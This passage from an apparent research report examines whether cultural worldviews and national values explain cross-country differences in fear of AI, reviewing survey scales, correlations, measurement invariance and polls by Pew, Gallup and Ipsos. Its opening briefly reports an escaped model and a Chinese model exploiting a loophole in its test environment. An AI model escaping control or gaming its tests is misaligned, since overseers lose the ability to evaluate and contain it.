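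A few articles and official statements cannot show what either public thought. An experiment could give better evidence by describing the incident to people in both countries and varying whether the escaped model was American or Chinese. If the danger itself shapes opinion, the model's nationality should make little difference to how frightened people are. Real incidents may also allow a comparison, because Thorbecke reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also exploited a loophole in its test environment.

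Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" too. His explanation fits the view that opinion follows danger. If he is right, the two countries will come to agree about frontier AI, but only after both have built models dangerous enough to convince them.

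## Do worldview surveys predict fear, and do they work outside the United States?

Cultural theory can explain why countries differ over frontier AI only if worldviews affect what individuals fear. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires since about 1990, mostly in the United States. They usually find the pattern the theory predicts, but it is weak, and the evidence on AI partly contradicts the theory.

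### From four types to two scales

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, turned the worldviews into survey scales using two opinion surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. The surveys weren't designed to test cultural theory, so he picked political questions that seemed to fit each worldview and combined the answers into a score. People scored as more hierarchist if they agreed with "I'm for my country, right or wrong", more individualist if they agreed that the most able rise to the top in America, and more egalitarian if they considered racial injustice a very serious problem. Dake later added a fatalist scale, with statements such as "Cooperating with others rarely works".

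In a 1991 study, Dake compared these scores with people's concern about 36 social issues. As Lord recounts in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (2018), hierarchists worried more about declining moral values, egalitarians about nuclear energy, and individualists about federal overregulation. Worldviews were more closely related to these concerns than personality or political orientation was.

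Some of the concerns, however, nearly repeated the statements used to measure the worldviews. One individualist statement was "I support less government regulation of business", and people who agree with that will probably worry about overregulation. A hierarchist statement was that young people lack discipline, and agreeing with it is close to worrying about moral decline. The result for nuclear energy is more impressive because most of the egalitarian statements were about inequality. Two of the eight, though, were criticisms of technological growth or the misuse of science.

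Kahan raised two other objections to Dake's scales. First, later researchers often found that answers to the statements on the same scale were barely related to each other, so the statements could hardly be measuring one worldview. Second, each worldview had its own scale, so the same person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory makes no clear prediction about what that person will fear.

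Kahan therefore replaced the four scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and measures grid, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism and measures group. Agreeing that "the women's rights movement has gone too far" moves a person towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life moves them towards individualism. Each person gets one score on each scale, so nobody can be assigned two opposite worldviews.

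Kahan's scales are also more consistent, meaning that people's answers to the statements on each scale are more closely related. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. In the United States, Kahan's six-statement short scales reached 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism.

Cultural theorists think that this gain in consistency had drawbacks. Kahan's map has no place for fatalists. He fills the high-grid, low-group corner with the cowboy from the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch as a strict hierarchy. Kahan suspects that fatalism is a personality trait rather than a worldview. Thompson and others also hold that only four or five ways of life can survive, whereas Kahan's scales allow any mixture. Kahan replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has tested that claim.

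The most serious loss is that the scales measure opinions, not social relations. In 1985 Rayner and Jonathan Gross published a method for measuring grid and group in an institution, but it was so laborious that, according to Lord, researchers never used it. To test Rayner's view that people's outlook changes with their setting, Kahan suggests moving people at random between places such as a university and a trading floor and seeing whether their fears change. He doubts that they would. His scales record only preferences, so they could not show whether AI company founders belong to a close-knit community.

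The two scales are also not clearly separate, although in theory a person's position on grid should be unrelated to their position on group. The correlation between Kahan's scales in American samples has risen from about 0.3 in his early work to above 0.5 in some later surveys, so they may increasingly be measuring the division between left and right. When the same Americans answer both Kahan's questions and a refined version of Dake's, the results agree only moderately, and neither set is consistently better at predicting which hazards people with each worldview will fear.

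### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that researchers had mistaken statistical significance for importance. In a large survey, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other explains. Lord reports that in an American study that repeated Dake's, worldviews explained an average of 3.4% of the variation in perceived risk. A British version of the scales explained about 5% in Europe.

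Xue and colleagues reached a similar result in 2014 by combining 17 studies of environmental risks that used Dake's scales or variants of them. As Lord summarises it, the average correlation with perceived risk was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. All three correlations have the sign the theory predicts, but the worldviews account for only 4%, 1.7% and 0.6% of the variation in perceived risk.

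If a correlation is 0.2 and both measures follow a bell curve, guessing that the more egalitarian of two strangers is more worried about the environment would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The difference is larger between the extremes. The most egalitarian tenth of the population would be, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations more worried than the least egalitarian tenth. If activists and lobbyists come mostly from the extremes, worldviews could matter more in politics than in opinion polls.

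Defenders of the theory can also blame the questionnaires. Random error in measuring worldviews or perceived risk weakens the correlation between them, and the standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a worldview scale had a reliability of 0.6 and a question about risk had one of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a true one of 0.2 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.31. This defence is reasonable, but even with the corrected figure, worldviews would explain just under 10% of the variation.

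The most detailed of the early European tests was done in Norwich, England. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, analysed interviews with 131 residents, averaging nearly an hour each. The residents rated 13 risks, including nuclear power, mugging, food colourings and war, in five ways, such as how risky and how unacceptable they were. They also answered an adapted version of Dake's questionnaire.

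Before the survey, Marris and colleagues derived 25 predictions from cultural theory, and 18 came true. They counted a prediction as successful if it held for any of the five ratings. This is a generous test, but at most about one prediction in eight would pass it by chance. Egalitarians were more worried about nuclear power, genetic engineering and the ozone layer, and hierarchists about mugging and terrorism. One failed prediction was that individualists would fear war because it disrupts trade. Individualists in Norwich feared it less than others did. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of the war in the Balkans, which hardly affected British business.

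The correlations followed the predicted pattern but were again weak. The highest correlation between any worldview and any rating was 0.34, and worldviews explained at most 14% of the variation in a rating. The psychometric approach, which uses ratings of characteristics such as dread, explained up to 50%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to cultural theory, because a person who has just rated ozone depletion as dreadful is likely to call it unacceptable too, while the worldview questions are about subjects such as discipline or equality, not the ozone layer.

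Few people in Norwich fitted a single worldview, which is a more awkward result for cultural theory. Only 14% scored above the midpoint on exactly one worldview scale. By that rule, the sample contained fourteen egalitarians, three hierarchists, one individualist and no fatalists. A looser rule, based on how far people were from the sample's average, assigned 46% of them to one worldview each. The share of a country's population counted as hierarchists therefore depends heavily on which rule researchers use.

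These correlations also limit how much worldviews can explain differences between countries. Suppose people's fear of AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 25 points. With a correlation of 0.2, a country whose people were on average half a standard deviation more egalitarian would be only 2.5 points more fearful. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, the most and least fearful of the 20 countries differed by at least 11 points. For egalitarianism alone to produce that gap, the average person in one country would have to be more egalitarian than about 98% of people in the other.

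### Egalitarians who like AI

The fullest test of worldviews on AI is *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, and 425 students who had just finished an AI course in an online master's degree. Most of the students worked in computing, but only 12% worked directly in AI.

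The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's. They added two other "cultural values", a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. The table gives the share of variation in the American adults' attitudes that their model explained with and without these four values.

| Attitude | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
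| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for using AI | 46% | 47% |
| Support for managing AI carefully | 9% | 24% |
| Support for government regulation of AI | 8% | 20% |

The model also included age, gender, education, income, politics and other personal characteristics. For the last three attitudes, it included people's views of AI's benefits too, which is why it could predict support for using AI almost as well without the values.

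Together, the four values explain far more than the 4% typical of egalitarianism and environmental risk, but cultural theory accounts for only part of this because only individualism and egalitarianism are worldviews. Scepticism, for instance, was measured partly by whether people were worried about where technology is leading. People with that worry will expect less benefit from AI, whatever kind of society they prefer. The published totals do not separate the contribution of the two worldviews from that of the other two values.

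The direction of the effects is a bigger problem. Individualists were more supportive of AI, as cultural theory predicts, but so were egalitarians, who according to the theory should distrust a technology that a few rich companies control. Egalitarians also expected more personal benefit from AI, and among the general public they were more supportive even of AI weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies.

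The wording of the questions may also explain this result. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Kahan's scales counter this by including statements that point in opposite directions, but the mixed scales were unreliable in pilot surveys, so the researchers used only statements that expressed individualism or egalitarianism positively. People who habitually agree would then score high on both and also say they support AI. However, the main results changed little when the researchers removed inattentive respondents, so habitual agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

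Kahan's research suggests another possibility, that people have to learn what a technology means for their side before their worldview affects their opinion of it. In a nanotechnology experiment that Lord describes, people who had read only a definition did not divide by worldview. Among those who read balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits, egalitarian communitarians saw the most risk and hierarchical individualists the least. The AI survey offers weak evidence of the same process. More egalitarian members of the public tended to support AI weapons more, but among the students, who knew more about AI, the more egalitarian tended to support them less. The students also differed from the public in age, income and nationality, which could explain the result.

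If Kahan is right, egalitarians should have turned against AI as they learned more about it. Researchers could test this by repeating the questions from the survey, which took place in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. They would also need new questions about frontier AI risk. The original survey covered AI in general and six uses, such as predictive policing, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but had no questions about misuse of general-purpose models or loss of human control.

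Newer surveys have larger samples or better questions about AI, but do not necessarily measure worldviews. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* used political ideology, party and demographic characteristics to explain who belonged to each of its four classes. *Conditional Values* comes closer to testing cultural theory, because it sorted 40,960 people into eleven profiles by their general values and social position, ignoring their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% to 62% across the profiles, and most of the disagreement was among people with the same profile. Secular reasoning was associated with more favourable views of AI in one profile and possibly with less favourable ones in another. The profiles are not cultural theory's four worldviews, but these results too suggest that broad outlooks explain only a modest part of what people think about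 AI.

### Which comes first

Even a reliable correlation would not show that worldviews cause fears. A person alarmed by pollution might come to distrust large companies and then favour more equality. Personality or political loyalty might also produce both the worldview and the fear. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume in their model that values come first. They reason, plausibly, that few Americans in 2021 cared enough about AI to change their values over it, but the assumption is less safe now that AI is a major political issue.

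In an experiment with 594 people in Britain, Lord tried to make some participants more egalitarian to test whether a change in worldview would change which risks worried them. They received a prompt that stressed egalitarian values, along with a reminder of their own death, because psychologists have found that thinking about death can make people defend their values more strongly. But the prompt did not change their scores for hierarchy or individualism, or their perceptions of risk.

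The experiment neither supports nor refutes the causal claim, because it did not change participants' worldviews. It does suggest that worldviews are hard to change during a survey, which fits Douglas's view better than Rayner's view that people change worldviews as they move between social settings. Rayner could fairly reply that reading a prompt is very different from changing jobs.

### Arkansas and Seoul

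Kahan expected his own scales to work poorly outside the United States. Douglas told him that they had an American feel, particularly in how they represented hierarchy, which drew on American disputes about race. One statement on the scales is that criminals and "welfare cheats" get all the breaks, and there is no reason to think a Swede or a Brazilian would take it the way an American would. Kahan's solution is to write new questions for each country.

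Lord did this for Britain by interviewing people about how they understood the draft statements, testing a revised set on 190 people, and then using the best of them in a nationally representative survey of 1,533. The final scales had nine statements on hierarchy and six on individualism. They predicted people's perceptions of risk broadly in line with cultural theory, even after controlling for left-right ideology. This is some of the better evidence that worldviews are more than a proxy for American party politics.

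Using the same questions in two countries has been less successful. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) compared online surveys of 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. Both surveys used 12 statements, three for each worldview, developed by the American political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith and others. The table shows how consistent the answers were, and how many points environmental concern rose or fell on a 0 to 10 scale when a person's worldview score was one standard deviation higher.

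| Worldview | Alpha, Arkansas | Alpha, Seoul | Effect on concern, Arkansas | Effect on concern, Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.76 | 0.67 | +0.81 | +0.32 |
| Individualist | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.36 | +0.21 |
| Hierarchist | 0.68 | 0.36 | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.44 |
| Fatalist | 0.74 | 0.64 | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

The hierarchy scale failed in Seoul. For a scale of three statements, an alpha of 0.68 implies an average correlation of about 0.41 between the answers, and an alpha of 0.36 implies about 0.16. In Seoul, the statement that the best way to get ahead is to do as you are told grouped mostly with the individualist statements. Perhaps people see obedience as a way to compete where exams and promotions largely decide their status.

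The individualist scale was equally consistent in both places, but individualists were less concerned about the environment than other people in Arkansas and more concerned in Seoul. This is evidence against the idea that people with the same worldview see dangers in the same way everywhere, though there may be other explanations. Three of the four worldviews went with more concern in Seoul, as would happen if some people there chose high numbers throughout. The surveys were also more than three years apart, and one covered a largely rural American state while the other covered a capital city.

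### Why averages may not be comparable

The hierarchy scale's failure in Seoul is an example of a general problem. A questionnaire has "measurement invariance" if people with the same underlying worldview give the same answers, apart from random error, whatever country they live in. Statisticians usually represent a person's answer to a question as

answer = *a* + *b* × *W* + error

*W* is the strength of the person's worldview, *b* is how strongly the question reflects it, and *a* is the expected answer when *W* is zero. Researchers check for invariance in stages, and passing each stage allows a further kind of comparison.

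Researchers first check that the same statements belong together in each country. If they do not, as with hierarchy in Seoul, the scale is not measuring the same thing and no comparison is safe. Next they check that *b* is the same, meaning that a given difference in worldview changes people's answers by the same amount in each country. If it is, they can compare how strongly the worldview predicts fear across countries. They can compare national averages only if *a* is also the same.

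Suppose two countries are equally hierarchist, with an average *W* of zero. People in both rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that society suffers because people disobey authority. In the first country, *a* is 4.5. In the second, it is 3.9 because "authority" reminds people of a former dictatorship. The national averages will differ by 0.6 points even though the countries are equally hierarchist. Interviewing more people will not remove this difference, because it reduces only random error. Adding questions will not remove it either if they all have the same bias.

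Researchers can test for this by fitting the equation in both countries at once, forcing *a* and *b* to be equal, and seeing whether the fit becomes much worse. If only a few questions worsen the fit, researchers can let those differ and compare the countries using the rest. Borozdina and colleagues checked consistency and which statements belonged together. Those checks give some reassurance about the other three scales, but they do not establish that averages from Arkansas and Seoul are comparable. The same requirement applies to Hofstede's national scores and to questions about how much people fear AI.

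To explain the difference between Beijing and Washington by their mix of worldviews, researchers have to test two claims that need different degrees of invariance. They need questions with the same *b* to test whether hierarchists in both capitals see frontier AI in much the same way, and the same *a* as well to test whether China has more hierarchists. New questions for each country, which Kahan advises, can show whether hierarchists fear particular dangers in each place, but they can't show which country has more hierarchists if the questionnaires are entirely separate. A survey in both countries would therefore need some shared statements alongside the local ones, and the researchers would have to show that the shared statements work the same way in Chinese and English before comparing the averages.

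## How far do countries differ in their views of AI?

Pollsters have compared opinions of AI in dozens of countries, though nobody has measured worldviews well enough to compare China with the United States. National averages differ widely, but opinions differ much more among people in the same country. Most of the poll questions are about jobs or general feelings, so the results are a poor guide to what people think about frontier AI risk.

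### Hopeful and worried at once

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and June 2026. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs and 9% expected more, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Another 13% expected little difference, and 25% were not sure. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, with 76% expecting fewer jobs, followed by Americans with 71%. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to destroy them (26%). People in high-income countries were also more worried than people elsewhere that AI would widen economic inequality.

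Gallup, another American pollster, has published results from the first 37 countries of a survey with Microsoft that will eventually cover 140. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concludes that optimism outweighs concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

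Pew's results seem to contradict this. In its median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how people in test interviews resisted the choice. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked separate yes-or-no questions about several feelings, so people could report both hope and worry, while Pew's respondents had to weigh excitement against concern.

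*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a poll of 32 countries by the French company Ipsos, also found mixed feelings. Excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, and often the same people felt both. How high a country ranks for nervousness therefore does not show whether its people want less AI.

### South Korea and the Philippines

A country's rank can change sharply with the question asked. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in any country. A year later, South Koreans tied for first place in expecting AI to reduce jobs. Opinion may have shifted in between, but people can also expect layoffs and still be excited about AI. A theory that treats South Koreans as simply calm or simply pessimistic about AI would get one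 of the two answers wrong.

The Philippines shows a similar reversal. In an international survey discussed below, Filipinos were the most worried of 29 publics that AI would take over many jobs. Yet when Pew asked what would happen to jobs, more people in the Philippines and Thailand answered "not sure" than "fewer jobs". People may worry about something because they don't know whether it will happen.

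The "not sure" answers also make the gap between rich and poor countries harder to interpret. If 40% of a country's people are unsure, at most 60% can expect fewer jobs. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were unsure. Some of the apparent optimism in poorer countries may therefore be a lack of opinion, which may become clear as education and news about AI spread.

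### Trust in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Pew also asked people which powers they trusted to regulate AI. The table combines the medians from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) with the 2026 medians from The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

| Trusted to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | Seven middle-income countries, 2026 |
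|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents the newer result as a Chinese lead. But the two columns cover different countries, so comparing them can't show that trust in the EU collapsed or trust in China soared. In 2026, China came first in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Some of the difference may still be real, because favourable views of China had grown in many middle-income countries over the past year, according to Pew researcher Moira Fagan.

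If that is why people trust China on AI, their answers reflect how they see China more than how they see AI. Diplomatic relations, trade and foreign investment could all affect how they see China, so these figures fit an explanation based on interests and institutions better than one based on fear of the technology.

Countries differ just as much in how far people trust their own governments to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore. Singaporeans were also more excited than nervous about AI, although Singapore is at least as rich as the United States. Trust in the authorities might explain why the two countries differ, as Howell's account of formal institutions would suggest, but a generally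 contented public might simply give favourable answers to both questions.

### How much nationality matters

The best evidence on the size of national differences comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The institutes asked how worried people were that "machines, computer programmes, and Artificial Intelligence" would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. They also asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. The paper counts ratings from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable.

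| Question | Average of 29 countries | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI taking over jobs | about 60% worried | Finland about 43%, United States 68%, Philippines 82% |
| Driverless car | 57% uncomfortable | Americans more uncomfortable than average, Japanese and South Koreans less |
| Robot surgery | about half uncomfortable | Americans near the average, Japanese and South Koreans more comfortable |

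The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, so some countries have a consistent outlook. But Americans were unusually wary of driverless cars and close to average on robot surgery, which suggests they judge each use of AI separately.

Bautista and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each attitude lies between countries rather than among people within them. This between-country share was only about 5 to 7%, depending on the question. A share this small is compatible with a gap of 39 percentage points between Finland and the Philippines.

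The researchers used a logistic model, which works with log-odds instead of percentages. If a share *p* of people are worried, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The model treats the differences among people in the same country as having a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If *τ* is the standard deviation of the countries' log-odds, then

between-country share = *τ*² / (*τ*² + 3.29)

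A share of 6% implies that *τ*² is 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94, or 0.21, so *τ* is about 0.46. An average of 60% worried corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Adding and subtracting 0.46 gives 0.86 and −0.05, so 70% of people would be worried in a country one standard deviation above the average, and 49% in a country one standard deviation below.

At the extremes, Finland is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average and the Philippines about 2.4 above it, a gap of 3.9. If countries follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 29 should typically be about four standard deviations apart, so a gap this large is expected with a between-country share of 6%.

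Because this share is small, knowing two people's nationalities helps little in predicting whether they agree. With these figures, two randomly chosen people would give different answers about 46% of the time if they were from the same country and about 48% of the time if they were from different countries. Yet a government that responds to majorities could face very different pressure where 49% of people are worried than where 70% are.

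The 5 to 7% is only a rough measure of how much countries matter. Some people answer carelessly or would answer differently next week, which inflates the measured disagreement within countries. If half of the variation within countries were random error, removing it would raise the share from 6% to about 11%. Nineteen of the 29 countries are European and China is not included, so a sample with more countries from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East might show larger national differences.

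Timing could have the opposite effect, because a country surveyed early might differ from one surveyed late even if opinion in both had changed in the same way. The institutes collected their answers between late 2022 and early 2026, a period in which ChatGPT made AI familiar to most of the world. But the result agrees with the 20-country study by Dong and colleagues, where nationality also accounted for only a few percent.

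### Losing a job and losing control

None of these results measures fear of frontier AI, because the main results of the large surveys above don't cover extinction or loss of control. Brauner and colleagues did ask people in Germany and China about AI destroying humanity, but their samples were far too small. In 2019, Gallup polled people in 142 countries, including China, for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The poll covered far more people, but those who expected mass unemployment and those who expected extinction would both have answered "harm".

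Some people outside the West also think about AI causing a catastrophe. In one of Gallup's test interviews in South Africa, a man who proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee also mentioned job losses in the country and said, "This thing is gonna kill us". A survey would need separate questions to measure his enthusiasm, his worry about jobs and his fear of catastrophe. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American pessimism partly to a feeling that AI is a risk to humanity as well as to jobs.

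Surveying the same countries about both dangers would help to separate the explanations. If countries ranked in the same order on both questions, job prospects would be a poor explanation, and a general national mood or way of answering surveys would look more likely. If the order changed, surveys about jobs would not help predict which publics want an agreement on frontier AI.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns the Chinese public. The *AI Index*, using Ipsos data from 2025, reports that excitement about AI products was highest in China and Indonesia, and that fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous about them. This is good evidence that many Chinese people like using AI, but it does not show that they think losing control of AI is unlikely or that they would oppose limits on the most capable models.

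### Can pollsters compare the answers?

Pollsters first have to decide how to treat people who have never heard of AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that a median of 34% of adults across the countries it surveyed had heard or read a lot about AI, and 14% had heard or read nothing at all. Gallup asks about attitudes only if people know that AI tools exist, as a median of 81% do across the 37 countries. Suppose 95% of adults in one country have heard of AI and 50% in another, and 60% of those people in each country feel positive about it. The reported results would be identical, although the positive group would be 57% of all adults in the first country and 30% in the second.

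People who have heard of AI may also mean different things by it. In Gallup's test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, participants usually thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup now describes common uses and names tools that are familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but it is no longer exactly the same in every country. The test interviews can reveal misunderstandings, but they cannot establish that "worried" is equally strong in every language. The same difficulty prevents researchers from comparing average worldview scores.

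Another problem is that online samples in poorer countries tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The *AI Index* warns of this in the 47-country survey behind the democracy study, citing Nigeria as an example. It adds that the differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. That is reassuring, but educated Nigerians who join online panels may still be unusual in ways those controls miss.

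The bias can make poor countries look too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI, depending on the question. In Howell's data, better-educated people within a country trusted AI more, so an online sample would exaggerate trust. But an online sample would exaggerate pessimism about work in middle-income countries, where Pew found that better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses.

Differences in interview method could also exaggerate how gloomy Americans are compared with the rest of the world. For its 2025 report, Pew Research Center surveyed Americans through its own standing panel, mostly online, and people in other countries through a separate survey, in which many spoke to an interviewer. People often give more positive answers when speaking to somebody. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ipsos polls mainly online in most countries and also finds Americans unusually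 pessimistic.

In authoritarian countries, people may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Political scientists can estimate how many do so with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three and a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed whether they do. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran list experiments in China in 2019 and found that support for the regime looked about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly.

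Subtracting 25 points from Chinese enthusiasm for AI would be wrong, because admitting to nervousness about a chatbot is much safer than criticising the Communist Party. But the government has made AI a national priority, so some people may treat a question about it as political. In Egypt, negative feelings about AI outnumbered positive ones, which is some evidence that people under authoritarian rule do not always give cheerful answers. A list experiment in China and the United States on fear of losing control of AI would show how far each public's direct answers can be trusted.

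### What the pattern supports

The small share of variation that lies between countries fits cultural theory, which expects people in every country to disagree. But it doesn't show that worldviews matter, because the other 93 to 95% includes every source of disagreement within a country, such as age, occupation, temperament and chance.

The mix of worldviews in each country also cannot plausibly explain the largest national gaps. If egalitarianism were as weakly related to worry about jobs as it is to perceptions of environmental risk, the average Filipino would have to be about five standard deviations more egalitarian than the average Finn to produce the gap in worry between the two countries.

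National values may set a country's starting opinion of AI, but they should change slowly, so they cannot explain how fast opinion has changed. The *AI Index* reports that the share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. By comparison, a typical country in the 29-country survey differs from the average by roughly 11 points in its worry about jobs. In a 15-country poll by the research company Public First, described by The Next Web, the balance of feeling about AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years.

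Uncertainty avoidance also predicts these attitudes poorly. Japan and South Korea have high published scores, 92 and 85, yet their people are among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery. The Philippines scores 44 but is the most worried country on all three questions. Greece fits the theory better, with the highest score of any country and unusually high worry about jobs.

Income and prospects explain more of the pattern. Pew found more pessimism about jobs in rich countries. In a multi-country poll described by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would improve society, while Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Age differences also support this explanation, since people at the start of their careers have the most working years at risk, whatever their country's values.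 People aged 18 to 34 were more worried about AI taking jobs than older people in countries as different as Canada, France, Sweden, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people over 64 rose from 58% to 63%. Finland and the Philippines are exceptions to the income pattern, because Finland is richer but less worried.

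If the danger itself shapes opinion, people who know more about AI should be more alarmed. Fagan reports that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and that greater awareness goes with expecting job losses. But Gallup found that people who used AI more often usually trusted it more and felt better about it. Both results may be right, because using a chatbot differs from reading about layoffs. Neither establishes cause and effect, because people who already trust AI may be the ones who choose to use it. As the models grew more capable between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, compared with 5 in Great Britain. This is roughly what Howell's theory predicts if the prospect of European rules reassured people, although most of those rules had yet to take effect.

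### Why English-speaking countries worry

Ipsos found in both 2025 and 2026 that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Gallup found a similar pattern, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Its senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell, quoted in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), listed the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta among the most worried countries. He had not yet seen results for Germany or France. English is a main or official language in five of these six countries, and most Dutch people speak it well, so the worry may be tied more to speaking English than to being Western.

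This is hard for cultural theory to explain if, as Douglas thought, America is especially individualist. The theory could accommodate the result if egalitarians were unusually numerous or influential in all these countries, but nobody has shown that they are. Hofstede's national values fit the result somewhat better. The United States, Australia and Great Britain have the three highest scores for individualism in his original study, and Kiss and Rosa-García found less trust in AI in more individualistic countries. Uncertainty avoidance again predicts the opposite of the result, because all the large English-speaking countries score fairly low on it.

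Shared wealth and democratic institutions explain part of the similarity, but people in Japan and Finland, which are also rich democracies, worry less about some uses of AI. Ipsos suggests that Americans' views of AI reflect their distrust of institutions and their belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". That may be true in the United States, where trust in the government to regulate AI is low, but applying it to New Zealand or Ireland would require separate evidence.

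Another possible explanation is that English-speaking countries share much of their news about AI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and their executives and critics issue their warnings in English, so a newspaper reader in Dublin or Auckland sees many of the same stories as one in Chicago. Goszczynska and colleagues explained the difference between Poland and Hungary in a similar way. But English-language news alone cannot make a public pessimistic, because Nigerians and Singaporeans read it too and are optimistic about AI, perhaps because Nigerians expect larger economic gains and Singaporeans trust their government to manage the risks.

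Canada would be a good place to test this explanation. English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians live under the same federal government but follow largely different news. If American news spreads the worry, English speakers should be more worried than French speakers of the same age, income and education, and French speakers who regularly follow English-language news should fall in between.

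## Does public fear become government policy?

Public opinion can affect an international agreement only if governments act on it. Most research on whether they do concerns older hazards, such as pesticides and air pollution, and compares the United States with Europe. Frontier AI policy is only a few years old, but some governments' actions already differ greatly from how their publics feel.

### Is Europe more cautious than America?

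Many commentators believe that Europeans regulate technology early because they fear it, while Americans wait for proof of harm because they like taking risks. The European Union (EU) included the precautionary principle in its 1992 Maastricht Treaty, which allows regulators to act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Genetically modified food seems to confirm the belief. Many Europeans refused to eat it, and the EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while Americans ate large amounts of it.

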